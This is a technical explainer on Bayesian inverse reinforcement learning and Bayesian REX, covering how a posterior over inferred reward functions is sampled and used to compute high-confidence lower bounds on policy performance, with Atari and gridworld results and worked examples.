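# Evaluating learned policies with a posterior distribution over inferred reward functions

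## Scoring a policy when the true reward is unknown

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every situation the program can meet. For many tasks people can't write this function down, so researchers infer it from human feedback, usually recordings of someone doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts went better. Many reward functions tend to fit the same feedback, and Bayesian methods keep all of them and give each a probability. Researchers can then score a policy, or way of behaving, under all of these functions, including those under which it does badly.

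### An Atari player with the score covered up

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on Atari video games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. In one of these games, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, and earns points for breaking them.

A *state* is the situation at one moment. In these experiments it consisted of four successive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. An *action* is one move of the controls, or no move at all. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each state. It usually gives each available action a probability, so an agent following the same policy can act differently in the same state. A *trajectory* is a recorded run of play, and a *rollout* is a trajectory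 produced by a particular policy.

A *reward function* R gives each state s a number R(s). The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers along the way:

R(trajectory) = R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)

Because returns vary from game to game, the usual measure of a policy is its *expected return*, the average over all the games it might play. (Many textbook versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below one.)

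The *true reward* is the one the human has in mind. In Breakout, that is the game score. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives left from the learner. They gave it twelve recorded games, the best of which scored only 32 points, with labels showing which game was better in each of the 66 possible pairs. The labels came from the hidden score rather than a person, so these experiments tested the inference without human error, but the experimenters could check every prediction against the score afterwards.

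### Inferring a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who tends to choose good actions but is not infallible. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter α is the confidence in the expert. When α is zero, the expert picks actions at random, and when it is very high, the expert almost never errs. A candidate reward function fits the demonstrations well if the expert's actions would be good under it.

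Q is slow to compute because it assumes perfect play under the candidate reward function. The computer has to solve the game for each candidate, which takes hours of training on Atari.

Comparisons avoid the cost. Given two recorded games and a candidate reward function, the computer adds up the rewards along each and checks whether the preferred game has the higher total. Since people make mistakes, the check has to tolerate some disagreement. Brown and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

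P(j preferred to i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

Here R(i) and R(j) are the returns of trajectories i and j. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(βR(j)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(j) − R(i)))), so only the difference between the two returns matters. The parameter β represents confidence in the labels. If j's return is higher by 2, the probability that j is preferred is 50% with β = 0, 55% with β = 0.1, 88% with β = 1, and nearly 100% with β = 10. Under this model, for any fixed β above zero, labelling mistakes are more likely when the two returns are closer. The probability of a whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs.

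Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all of these probabilities unchanged. The labels therefore can't distinguish large rewards with unreliable labels from small rewards with reliable ones, so the experimenter has to fix the scale by convention. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues set β to 1 and held the overall size of the reward function's weights constant.

### Why the feedback does not settle the reward

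Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the problem with a toy world of four states. The expert keeps heading for state 1, and from there the expert's preferred action leads at random to state 1, 2 or 3. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain this behaviour, since state 1 is the way to reach the other two. Watching the expert for longer doesn't help, because the expert would act the same way in all three cases.

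The same behaviour can be consistent with many reward functions, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and any observed behaviour is consistent with it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the more recent term *partial identifiability*, which it defines as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

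Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Some remains because no feedback constrains the reward for events that can't happen. Some also comes from bonuses that cancel. Suppose rewards may depend on the move from one state to the next, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where h is any function of the state that is zero in states that end the game. Over a whole game, the bonus added on entering each state is subtracted on leaving it, so only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. If h(s₀) is the same for all games, every return shifts by the same amount and comparisons between whole games don't change.

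A constant added to every reward can also go undetected. Adding 1 to the reward of every state adds 50 to the return of every 50-step clip, so comparisons between clips of equal length don't change. But where a game can end early, the constant can change which policy is best, because it rewards the player for staying alive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that preferences based on summed reward can't recover the constant in such tasks. Comparisons between whole games of different lengths do give some information about it.

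Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, which give only the order. If people prefer one game to the other 60% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in a second pair, we can infer that the gap in reward is larger in the second pair. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data rank the policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant, and the cancelling bonuses shift every policy's expected return by the same amount, so neither changes the ranking. Both change the scores, which is another reason to fix the scale.

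Knowing only the order of trajectories is less useful, because a policy can produce different trajectories with different probabilities, and its expected return depends on the sizes of their returns as well as their order. Suppose three games have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Both functions put the games in the same order. A policy that produces the worst or the best game with equal probability has an expected return of 5 under either function. A policy that always produces the middle game has a return of 1 under the first function and 9 under the second, so which policy is better depends on the reward function.

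Twelve recorded games also leave out most of what a policy could do. If the better games were also the longer ones, a reward for each broken brick and a reward for each frame survived may both explain the rankings, but they can score a new policy completely differently.

### Bayes' rule for reward functions

Bayes' rule turns "many reward functions fit" into a statement of how plausible each one is:

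P(R | data) = P(data | R) × P(R) / P(data)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of reward function R before any feedback. P(data | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed feedback if R were the true reward. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives this likelihood. P(R | data) is the *posterior*, the probability of R given the feedback. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

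For example, suppose two Breakout games last equally long, game j breaks three bricks, game i breaks one, and j is labelled as preferred. Consider three candidate reward functions, each with a prior of one third: plus one per brick, a small reward per frame survived, and minus one per brick. With β = 1, the differences in return (j minus i) are 2, 0 and −2, and the likelihoods of the label are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Normalising these gives posterior probabilities of about 59%, 33% and 8%. A second comparison with the same label and differences changes them to about 75%, 24% and 1%.

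The survival reward becomes less probable only because these games last equally long but differ in the number of bricks. If both rewards had produced the same gap in every recorded pair, their likelihoods would have been identical, and adding more such pairs would never have moved their relative odds from the prior. Bayes' rule expresses the ambiguity described in the previous section as probability spread over several answers, but doesn't remove it.

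The prior matters most where the data give no information about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward beforehand, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior (both concentrated near zero) when most states are expected to have negligible reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have little or none.

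Many reward-learning methods skip the posterior and return a *point estimate*, a single reward function that they then treat as the true one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that keeping the posterior helps in finding policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and in choosing which further data to gather. A real problem has too many candidate reward functions to list as above, so in practice a computer draws a large sample of them from the posterior.

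### Evaluating a policy without seeing rewards

Policy evaluation in reinforcement learning usually relies on observed rewards. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) estimates a lower bound on a new policy's expected return before the policy is run, using trajectories from older policies with the reward recorded at every step. The method multiplies each recorded return by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. It then uses these weighted returns to compute a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. In one test, a simulated car climbing a hill, returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weighted returns from 100,000 trajectories had an average of 0.191 and gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. The uncertainty in this estimate comes from sampling error, which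 more trajectories reduce.

Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that this method requires the demonstrator's policy and recorded rewards, and that neither is available when learning from demonstrations. Running the new policy doesn't reveal the rewards either. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues played each policy 100 times, which gave them a good picture of its behaviour, but the value of that behaviour still depended on the reward function.

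They state the resulting problem as follows. Take an *evaluation policy* π_eval (the policy to be scored), the data D and a confidence level 1 − δ. Let R* be the true reward and g(π_eval, R*) the policy's performance under it, for instance its expected return. Find a number ĝ(π_eval, D), computed without access to R*, such that

Pr( g(π_eval, R*) ≥ ĝ(π_eval, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the policy's true performance should be at least ĝ with a probability of at least 95%.

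*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that learned to lift patients out of bed from an expert's demonstrations. Before putting the robot to work, the hospital would want a bound on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best one. If the bound is too loose, the robot can request more demonstrations.

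Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Brown and Niekum then used samples from the posterior over reward functions to bound a policy's loss on small navigation and driving tasks. In 2020, Brown and colleagues introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which replaced the model of the expert's actions with rankings of trajectories. This reduced the computation enough for the method to be used on Atari games.

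A useful lower bound has to be close to the policy's true performance as well as below it. A bound of minus one billion would satisfy the inequality for almost any policy, but it would be useless. Bayesian REX calculates the 95% as a share of the reward functions sampled from the posterior, so a bad prior or a poor model of the labels makes that percentage wrong too.

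## Drawing reward functions from the posterior

A common way to sample reward functions from the posterior is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. With a suitable rule for choosing each step, the walk in the long run spends time in each region of that space in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The reward functions it visits then serve as a sample from the posterior.

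The simplest rule is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The computer makes a small random change to the current reward function and compares the posterior probabilities of the new version and the old one. If the new one is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is half as probable, the walk moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the computer never has to calculate the denominator in Bayes' rule, because the comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. It still must calculate the prior and the likelihood for every new version, so the method is only practical if the likelihood is quick to calculate.

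### Why expert actions make sampling slow

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL), the data D are the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took there. The full likelihood is a product with one factor for each recorded pair (s, a):

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(αQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s,b))

Here Q\*(s,a) is the action's value under optimal play, and b runs over all available actions. This form is called a softmax. Suppose the expert moves left. Under one candidate reward function, moving left is worth 5 and moving right is worth 4, so with α = 1 the probability of the expert's move is 73%. Under a second candidate with the two values swapped, it is 27%, so this one move multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by 2.7.

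These values assume the best possible play under the candidate reward function, so each proposal means solving a new control problem.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work. It keeps the best policy for the current reward function, and as long as that policy is still the best one after a small change, the new values follow from simple linear formulas. When the change makes some other action better, a few rounds of repair usually turn the old policy into the new best one. The sampler needs to know the probability of every transition between states, and it slows down quickly as the world grows. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, timed it on square grids. It took 0.86 seconds per effective sample with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144. (Neighbouring stops on a random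 walk resemble each other, so the number of effective samples is the number of independent samples that the walk is worth.)

Their own method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation. It proposes the action values first and then works out which reward function would produce them:

R(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

This takes one subtraction per action instead of a search for the best policy, and the time per effective sample on the 144-state grid fell to 0.77 seconds. But on three standard control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still needed 2 to 19 hours.

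*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids recalculating the action values by using a library of earlier tasks with known reward functions and recorded expert behaviour. A candidate reward function gets a high likelihood if experts with similar rewards acted similarly in similar states. One of the paper's examples is medical records, where clinicians' notes state the goal of a treatment. The method can't be used without such a library, and many tasks don't have one.

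Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample for Atari would take more than 10 hours of training on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. Brown and Niekum add that the steps of the walk can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the last.

### Bayesian REX step by step

Bayesian REX learns from rankings, so it never has to solve the game. But a reward function that takes pixels as input is normally a deep network with many thousands of weights, and a random walk over all of them would be slow. Bayesian REX therefore trains most of the network once and samples only the weights of the last layer.

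The first part is *pre-training*. The network takes in four stacked frames and outputs 64 numbers, the *features* φ(s) of the state. Brown and colleagues trained it on five jobs at once, all with the same twelve recorded games:

- identify the action taken between two successive states
- predict the features of later states from the current features and the actions
- estimate how many time steps separate two states from the same game
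- reconstruct the original frames from the features
- predict which of two clips comes from the better-ranked game.

Only the last task uses the rankings. A network trained on the rankings alone could learn accidental differences between the twelve ranked games and miss things that matter for the true reward. The other tasks train it to represent more of the state. Identifying an action, for example, requires tracking the part of the screen that the player controls, and estimating elapsed time requires representing long-term progress. For most games, the training data were 60,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 steps long. The choice of tasks affects how well the learned rewards work in play.

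The network is then frozen, apart from a final layer of 64 weights w. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆₄φ₆₄(s)

Because the weights are the same in every state, the return of a whole trajectory τ is also a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over all states in τ

The 64 totals in Φ(τ) are the trajectory's *feature counts*. The computer calculates them once for each of the twelve games and stores them, and after that it never has to look at the frames again. The probability of a label becomes

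P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(j) − Φ(i))))

The sampling itself is a short loop:

1. Start with a random w of length one, meaning that the squares of the 64 weights add up to one.
2. Add a little random noise to every weight and rescale the result to length one. This is the proposal w′.
3. Multiply the probabilities of all 66 labels under w′, then multiply by the prior. Divide the result by the same product for w.
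4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio from step 3, move to w′. Otherwise stay at w. Record the current weights either way and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose there is one label and two features, the preferred game's feature counts minus the other game's are (3, −1), and β = 1. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give the preferred game a reward 1.0 higher than the other game's, so the label has a probability of 73%. The weights (0.8, 0.6) make the difference 1.8 and the probability 86%. If both sets of weights have the same prior, the sampler always accepts a move from the first to the second and accepts the reverse move 85% of the time, so it still visits the less probable weights, but less often.

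The example also shows that a label's influence depends on the size of the features. With β fixed at 1 and w at length one, a network that produced features twice as large would double every gap in return, and the sampler would treat the same labels as more reliable.

Brown and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, which turns w by a little over two degrees at each step. For Seaquest, a submarine game, they used 0.05. The step size is a compromise because, as Bajgar and colleagues explain, most proposals are rejected when steps are large, while small steps produce samples that are nearly copies of each other. In the Atari runs, Brown and colleagues took 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 as a *burn-in* period in which the walk still depends on its random starting point, and kept every 20th step of the rest. That left 9,750 reward functions, so the 200,000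 samples mentioned in their paper's main text are steps before this thinning.

The walk may not reach every plausible region in 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues' performance bounds assume fast mixing (the walk gets around quickly), good features and accurate rankings. The posterior covers uncertainty about w only, and takes the features as given.

### What freezing the network saves

Let m be the number of trajectories, T their length, N the number of proposals, k the number of features and |R| the computation in one pass through the network. If every weight could change, each proposal would require a pass for every frame of every trajectory, for a total of O(mTN|R|). Freezing the network reduces this to O(mT|R| + mkN), because the passes happen once and each proposal then takes only mk multiplications.

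For twelve games of 1,000 frames each and 200,000 proposals, the first formula gives 2.4 billion passes through the network, and the second gives 12,000 passes plus 768 multiplications per proposal. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics card. This doesn't include pre-training, for which they used the same model of graphics card as in their 10-hour estimate for Bayesian IRL. Pre-training doesn't have to be repeated when new rankings of new games go into the sampler.

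### A prior on the worst game

The constant length of w already limits the possible reward functions. Brown and colleagues also required that the lowest-ranked game not have a negative return, because they wanted reward functions that would work well when a reinforcement learning program trained on them.

The formula in their appendix has a misprint. It allows a reward function only if exp(βw·Φ(τ₁)) is below zero, where τ₁ is the lowest-ranked game, and since an exponential is never negative, this would exclude everything. The surrounding text describes the rule they meant:

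P(w) = constant if w·Φ(τ₁) ≥ 0, and zero otherwise

Brown and colleagues argue that this prior is harmless. In their view, it only shifts the range of the returns, and the likelihood of a ranking doesn't change when the rewards are shifted or rescaled. This is right for a constant c added to every *return*, because the constant cancels:

(R(j) + c) − (R(i) + c) = R(j) − R(i)

It is wrong for a constant added to the reward at every *step*, unless the games are equally long. If game j lasts T_j steps and game i lasts T_i steps, the gap becomes

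(R(j) + cT_j) − (R(i) + cT_i) = R(j) − R(i) + c(T_j − T_i)

If two games have equal returns but one lasts 1,000 steps and the other 600, adding 0.01 to the reward at each step puts the longer game ahead by 4. With β = 1, this raises the probability that the longer game is preferred from 50% to 98%. Rescaling the reward can also change preference probabilities, because β is fixed.

The prior excludes any weights that give the worst game a negative return. It doesn't just shift the returns, because the formula w·φ(s) has no separate constant that the sampler could raise until the worst game reaches zero. For example, a reward function for Breakout might give plus one per brick and minus 0.01 per frame. If the player broke one brick in 200 frames in the worst game, its return would be −1, and the prior would exclude this reward function even if it ranked all twelve games correctly. The remaining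 reward functions that agree with the rankings give every recorded game a return of at least zero, which probably tilts the posterior towards rewarding a player for staying in the game.

### Ranked bad play against expert play

Bayesian REX is much faster than Bayesian IRL, but it learns from a different kind of data, and it's not obvious which kind is more informative. Brown and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grids of six by six squares, which are small enough to run Bayesian IRL on. Each square had some combination of four yes-or-no features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them. Every demonstration lasted 20 steps. After sampling from the posterior, they computed the best policy for the mean reward function and measured its *policy loss*, which is how much less return it earned than the best possible policy under the true reward.

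The bad demonstrations were random walks, ranked by their true return. When Bayesian REX received only optimal demonstrations, the experimenters also generated random walks and labelled every demonstration as better than every random walk. The table gives the average policy loss for different numbers of demonstrations.

| Method and data | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
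| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations above random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

With ten or more demonstrations, Bayesian REX did as well with ranked random walks as Bayesian IRL did with optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX did badly with two, since two walks give only one pairwise comparison, while ten give 45.

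Bayesian IRL learned almost nothing from the random walks, and adding more walks didn't help. This was expected, because the method assumes a competent expert, and the experimenters had set the parameter for confidence in that expert to 50. They also tried a fairer version that treats the top-ranked walks as good examples and the bottom-ranked ones as bad. With 20 walks, its lowest loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

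Bayesian IRL outperformed Bayesian REX when all the demonstrations were optimal. The loss of Bayesian REX stopped falling at 0.034, presumably because a label ranking an expert above a random walk gives little information about which of two good runs is better.

Conditions on these grids favored both methods, because the rankings had no errors and the samplers used the same four features that determined the true reward. On Atari, by contrast, the network has to learn its features from twelve games. The results are still a reasonable guide for tasks small enough to solve repeatedly, where they favor Bayesian IRL for a few near-perfect demonstrations and rankings for a varied set of mediocre ones. The original form of Bayesian IRL is too slow for larger tasks.

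### Cheaper substitutes for sampling

Researchers also use several approximations that don't require a long random walk.

An *ensemble* is a set of reward networks trained separately, with different random starting weights and different portions of the data. The disagreement between them is used as an estimate of the uncertainty. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five for comparison.

*Dropout* uses one network and switches off a random selection of its weights each time it runs. Brown and colleagues applied 50 random selections to the last layer and treated each resulting reward function as a sample. They caution that the spread of these samples doesn't necessarily shrink as the data grow, although a measure of uncertainty due to limited data should. On Atari, ensembles and dropout both gave some policies badly misleading scores.

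A *Laplace approximation* finds the most probable weights and centers a normal distribution on them, narrow in the directions where the posterior falls off steeply and wide where it falls off slowly. It describes only one peak, which is a drawback because the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning typically has several, according to Ramachandran and Amir.

*Variational inference* takes a family of simple distributions, often normal ones, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. This turns sampling into an optimisation problem, which is usually much faster. AVRIL, a variational method from 2021, took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

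AVRIL is faster than sampling, but its posterior is less accurate. Bajgar and colleagues ran both methods on a three-by-three grid with a goal worth 10 and a hazard worth −30. For some squares, AVRIL's range of plausible rewards was about four times narrower than the sampled one, and the true rewards of the goal and the hazard were extremely unlikely under its posterior. AVRIL loses much of the uncertainty because it ties the rewards to a single best guess of the action values. The sampled posterior even allowed for a mildly negative reward at the goal, because the game ended there and the expert might have been hurrying to escape from worse squares. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used MCMC after a variational method's uncertainty estimates proved too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next.

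### How close variational inference can get

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which is meant to keep the speed without the overconfidence. A neural network estimates the mean and standard deviation of each action value, and how the values of different actions vary together. QVIRL then computes the rewards by the same subtraction as ValueWalk. The subtraction uses the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several normally distributed quantities and so isn't itself normally distributed. QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has approximately the right mean and variance. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the expert's actions and penalises moving the reward distribution away from the prior.

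The test used 100 random 8×8 grids, with five short expert demonstrations on each. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples per grid as the reference posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk (reference) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Difference from the reference in predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

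The first row gives the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that don't overlap.

QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, while AVRIL's did so barely half the time. But QVIRL's predicted actions were 0.207 away from the reference, not much better than AVRIL's, so well-calibrated reward intervals don't guarantee the right posterior over behaviour.

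The tails of the distribution also seem to be less accurate than its centre. When the experimenters trained cautious policies to do well in the worst tenth of cases, the policy based on QVIRL had an average return of 49.7 in those cases, against 62.1 for the one based on ValueWalk. (Returns are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100.) A pessimistic score depends on the tails, so an approximation that is accurate enough for an average may not be for a lower bound.

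QVIRL can also learn from Atari pixels, and unlike Bayesian REX it trains the whole network together with the posterior. With 20 expert games of Pong, its policy averaged 19.7 points, close to the 20.0 of a strong method that learns only a point estimate. This is evidence that the policy plays well, but not that the posterior is accurate, because no sampler can produce a reference posterior at that scale. QVIRL also needs games from a competent expert, whereas Bayesian REX can learn from twelve poor games with rankings. Once the features are frozen, sampling 64 weights takes minutes, so Bayesian REX has little need for a faster approximation.

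## From one score to a distribution of scores

The Atari experiments used 9,750 sampled weight vectors, and a policy has a different expected return under each. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a single matrix multiplication gives all of these returns, which is faster than computing them one by one.

### One estimate of behaviour, thousands of scores

The return of a game with feature counts Φ(τ) is w·Φ(τ), and a policy's expected return is the average of this over games. The weights are the same in every game, so they come out of the average:

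V(π, w) = E[w·Φ(τ)] = w·E[Φ(τ)] = w·Φ(π)

Here E stands for the average over games, and Φ(π) is how much of each feature the policy collects in an average game. Φ(π) describes the policy's behaviour and doesn't depend on the weights, so one estimate of it serves for every reward function. Brown and colleagues played each policy 100 times and averaged the feature counts. They then put the sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, one per row, and multiplied:

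scores = W Φ(π)

With 9,750 rows and 64 features, this takes 624,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a laptop. The saving also applies in worlds small enough for exact policy evaluation. In a world with |S| states, one exact evaluation takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so evaluating N reward functions separately would take N|S|³. With linear rewards, the total is |S|³ + Nk, where k is the number of features.

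The result is a list of scores for one policy, and their average is the *posterior mean score*. The *5% lower bound* is the score 5% of the way up the list when sorted from lowest to highest, the 488th of 9,750. The policy scores at least this much under about 95% of the sampled reward functions. The papers call this bound the 0.05 *value at risk* (0.05-VaR), a term from finance.

The calculation treats Φ(π) as exact, although it is estimated from only 100 games. If single-game returns under some reward function have a standard deviation of 20, their average over 100 games has a standard error of 2, which the lower bound does not account for. Playing more games reduces this error but not the spread of the scores.

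### The mean score needs only one reward function

Let w̄ be the average of the N sampled weight vectors. Then for any policy,

(w₁·Φ + w₂·Φ + … + w_N·Φ) / N = ((w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N)·Φ = w̄·Φ

The left-hand side is the posterior mean score, and the right-hand side is the score under the average reward function. Keeping only w̄ and discarding the 9,750 vectors would therefore give exactly the same mean scores and the same ranking of policies by mean score. The result also holds without linear features, as long as the return is a sum of rewards, because one can average the reward functions at each state and then add up the averages along each game.

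Ranking policies by their mean scores is the same as ranking them with w̄ as a point estimate of the weights. This is easy to miss because averaging over a posterior seems to account for uncertainty. Uncertainty affects the ranking only through w̄, which depends on the whole posterior and generally differs from the most probable weight vector.

The distribution adds information about the spread of a policy's scores. The 5% lower bound has no shortcut like the one above, because the reward function at one policy's 5% mark can be quite different from the one at another's. We need the whole sample to find the bound.

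### An idle policy and an active one

Suppose a shooting game has two reward features, targets hit and hundreds of steps survived. An active policy hits 10 targets and survives 1,000 steps in an average game, so its feature counts are (10, 10). An idle policy never shoots but survives 10,000 steps, so its feature counts are (0, 100). The posterior consists of four equally likely weight vectors.

| Weights (per target, per 100 steps) | Active policy | Idle policy |
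|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 15 | 50 |
| (1, 0.4) | 14 | 40 |
| (1, 0.3) | 13 | 30 |
| (1, −0.4) | 6 | −40 |
| **Mean** | 12 | 20 |
| **Lowest** | 6 | −40 |

The average weight vector, (1, 0.2), gives the active policy 12 and the idle policy 20, the same as their mean scores. We would therefore pick the idle policy by mean score, but the active one by lowest score, which is what the 5% lower bound amounts to with only four samples.

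All four vectors give targets the same weight, but their survival weights span a range of 0.9. The active policy has 10 units of survival, so its scores span 9 points, while the idle policy has 100 units and a span of 90. In general, the variance of a policy's score is ΦᵀΣΦ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. A policy has a wide distribution of scores if it collects a lot of something whose value is still uncertain after the feedback.

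The lower bound ranks the idle policy below the active one here only because one of the four vectors penalises survival. If that vector were (1, 0.2) instead, the lowest scores would be 12 for the active policy and 20 for the idle one, and we would pick the idle policy under both ways of choosing. Pessimism protects only against the reward functions in the sample. It can also lead us to reject the better policy, as the lower bound in the table would if the human wanted the player to survive as long as possible.

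### Why the weights need a fixed scale

Rescaling a reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it does change its weight in an average with other reward functions. Suppose we triple the last vector in the table to (3, −1.2). The scores under it triple to 18 for the active policy and −120 for the idle one, so the active policy still ranks first. But the mean scores become 15 and 0, which reverses the ranking by mean score, although the ranking under each of the four reward functions is unchanged.

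The scores are therefore meaningful only when all the reward functions are on a common scale. In the toy example, every target hit is worth 1. Bayesian REX scales the weights so that their squares add up to one. In their earlier work on policy loss, Brown and Niekum made the absolute values of the weights add up to one, because otherwise rescaling the weights could turn any non-zero loss into any other.

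These conventions aren't equivalent. A reward function that depends on a single feature has a weight of 1 under either convention. If a function spreads its weight evenly over 64 features, each weight is 1/8 when the squares add up to one and 1/64 when the absolute values do. The choice of convention therefore changes the relative size of the two functions by a factor of eight.

### Bounding the loss instead of the return

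An expected return of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing what the best policy would have earned. Brown and Niekum bounded the policy loss instead. For every sampled reward function R_i, they found the best possible policy and computed

Z_i = V\*(R_i) − V(π, R_i)

where V\*(R_i) is the expected return of the best policy under R_i. A high loss is bad, so here we want an upper bound. The simplest choice is to sort the losses from lowest to highest and take the one at the α quantile, for example the 950th of 1,000 for α = 0.95.

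With a limited number of samples, though, the 950th loss could easily lie below the true 95% quantile of the posterior. If the samples are independent, the number of them that fall below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of Nα and a standard deviation of √(Nα(1−α)). Brown and Niekum therefore moved further up the list, to position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st loss.

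*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) gives the exact binomial version. By that calculation, the 961st loss has about a 94% probability of being above the true quantile and the 962nd has about 96%, so the approximation is one place too low, which hardly matters in practice.

The parameter α sets how bad a reward function we want to guard against, while δ covers only the error from having a finite sample. Bayesian REX uses δ for the 5% itself and makes no allowance for sampling error. Adding one would move its lower bound from the 488th score to about the 452nd, if the 9,750 samples were independent. Neighbouring steps of a random walk are not independent, which is why Brown and Niekum also kept only every 20th step. After 10,000 steps and a burn-in of 100, they had 495 reward functions, and for α = 0.95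 the bound was the 478th loss.

### When return and loss disagree

The policy with the highest worst-case return can differ from the one with the smallest worst-case loss. If the last vector in the toy example were (1, −0.2) and the two policies were the only ones available, the lowest return would be 8 for the active policy and −20 for the idle one, so the active policy would look safer. But under (1, 0.5) the active policy would earn 15 and the idle one 50, a loss of 35 for the active policy. The idle policy's largest loss would be only 28, under (1, −0.2), so it would be the safer choice by worst-case loss.

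The return is the natural measure of how much harm a policy could do. The loss is more useful for deciding whether to look for a better policy, since it doesn't penalize a policy for doing badly when every alternative would have done badly too.

Loss is much more expensive to compute, because it needs the best policy under every sampled reward function, at hours of training each on Atari. A cheaper option is to compare the policy with a known baseline, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do with the demonstrator's behaviour:

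difference = w·(Φ(π) − Φ(baseline))

This again takes a single matrix product for the whole sample. In the table above, the idle policy's advantage over the active one is 35, 26, 17 and −46.

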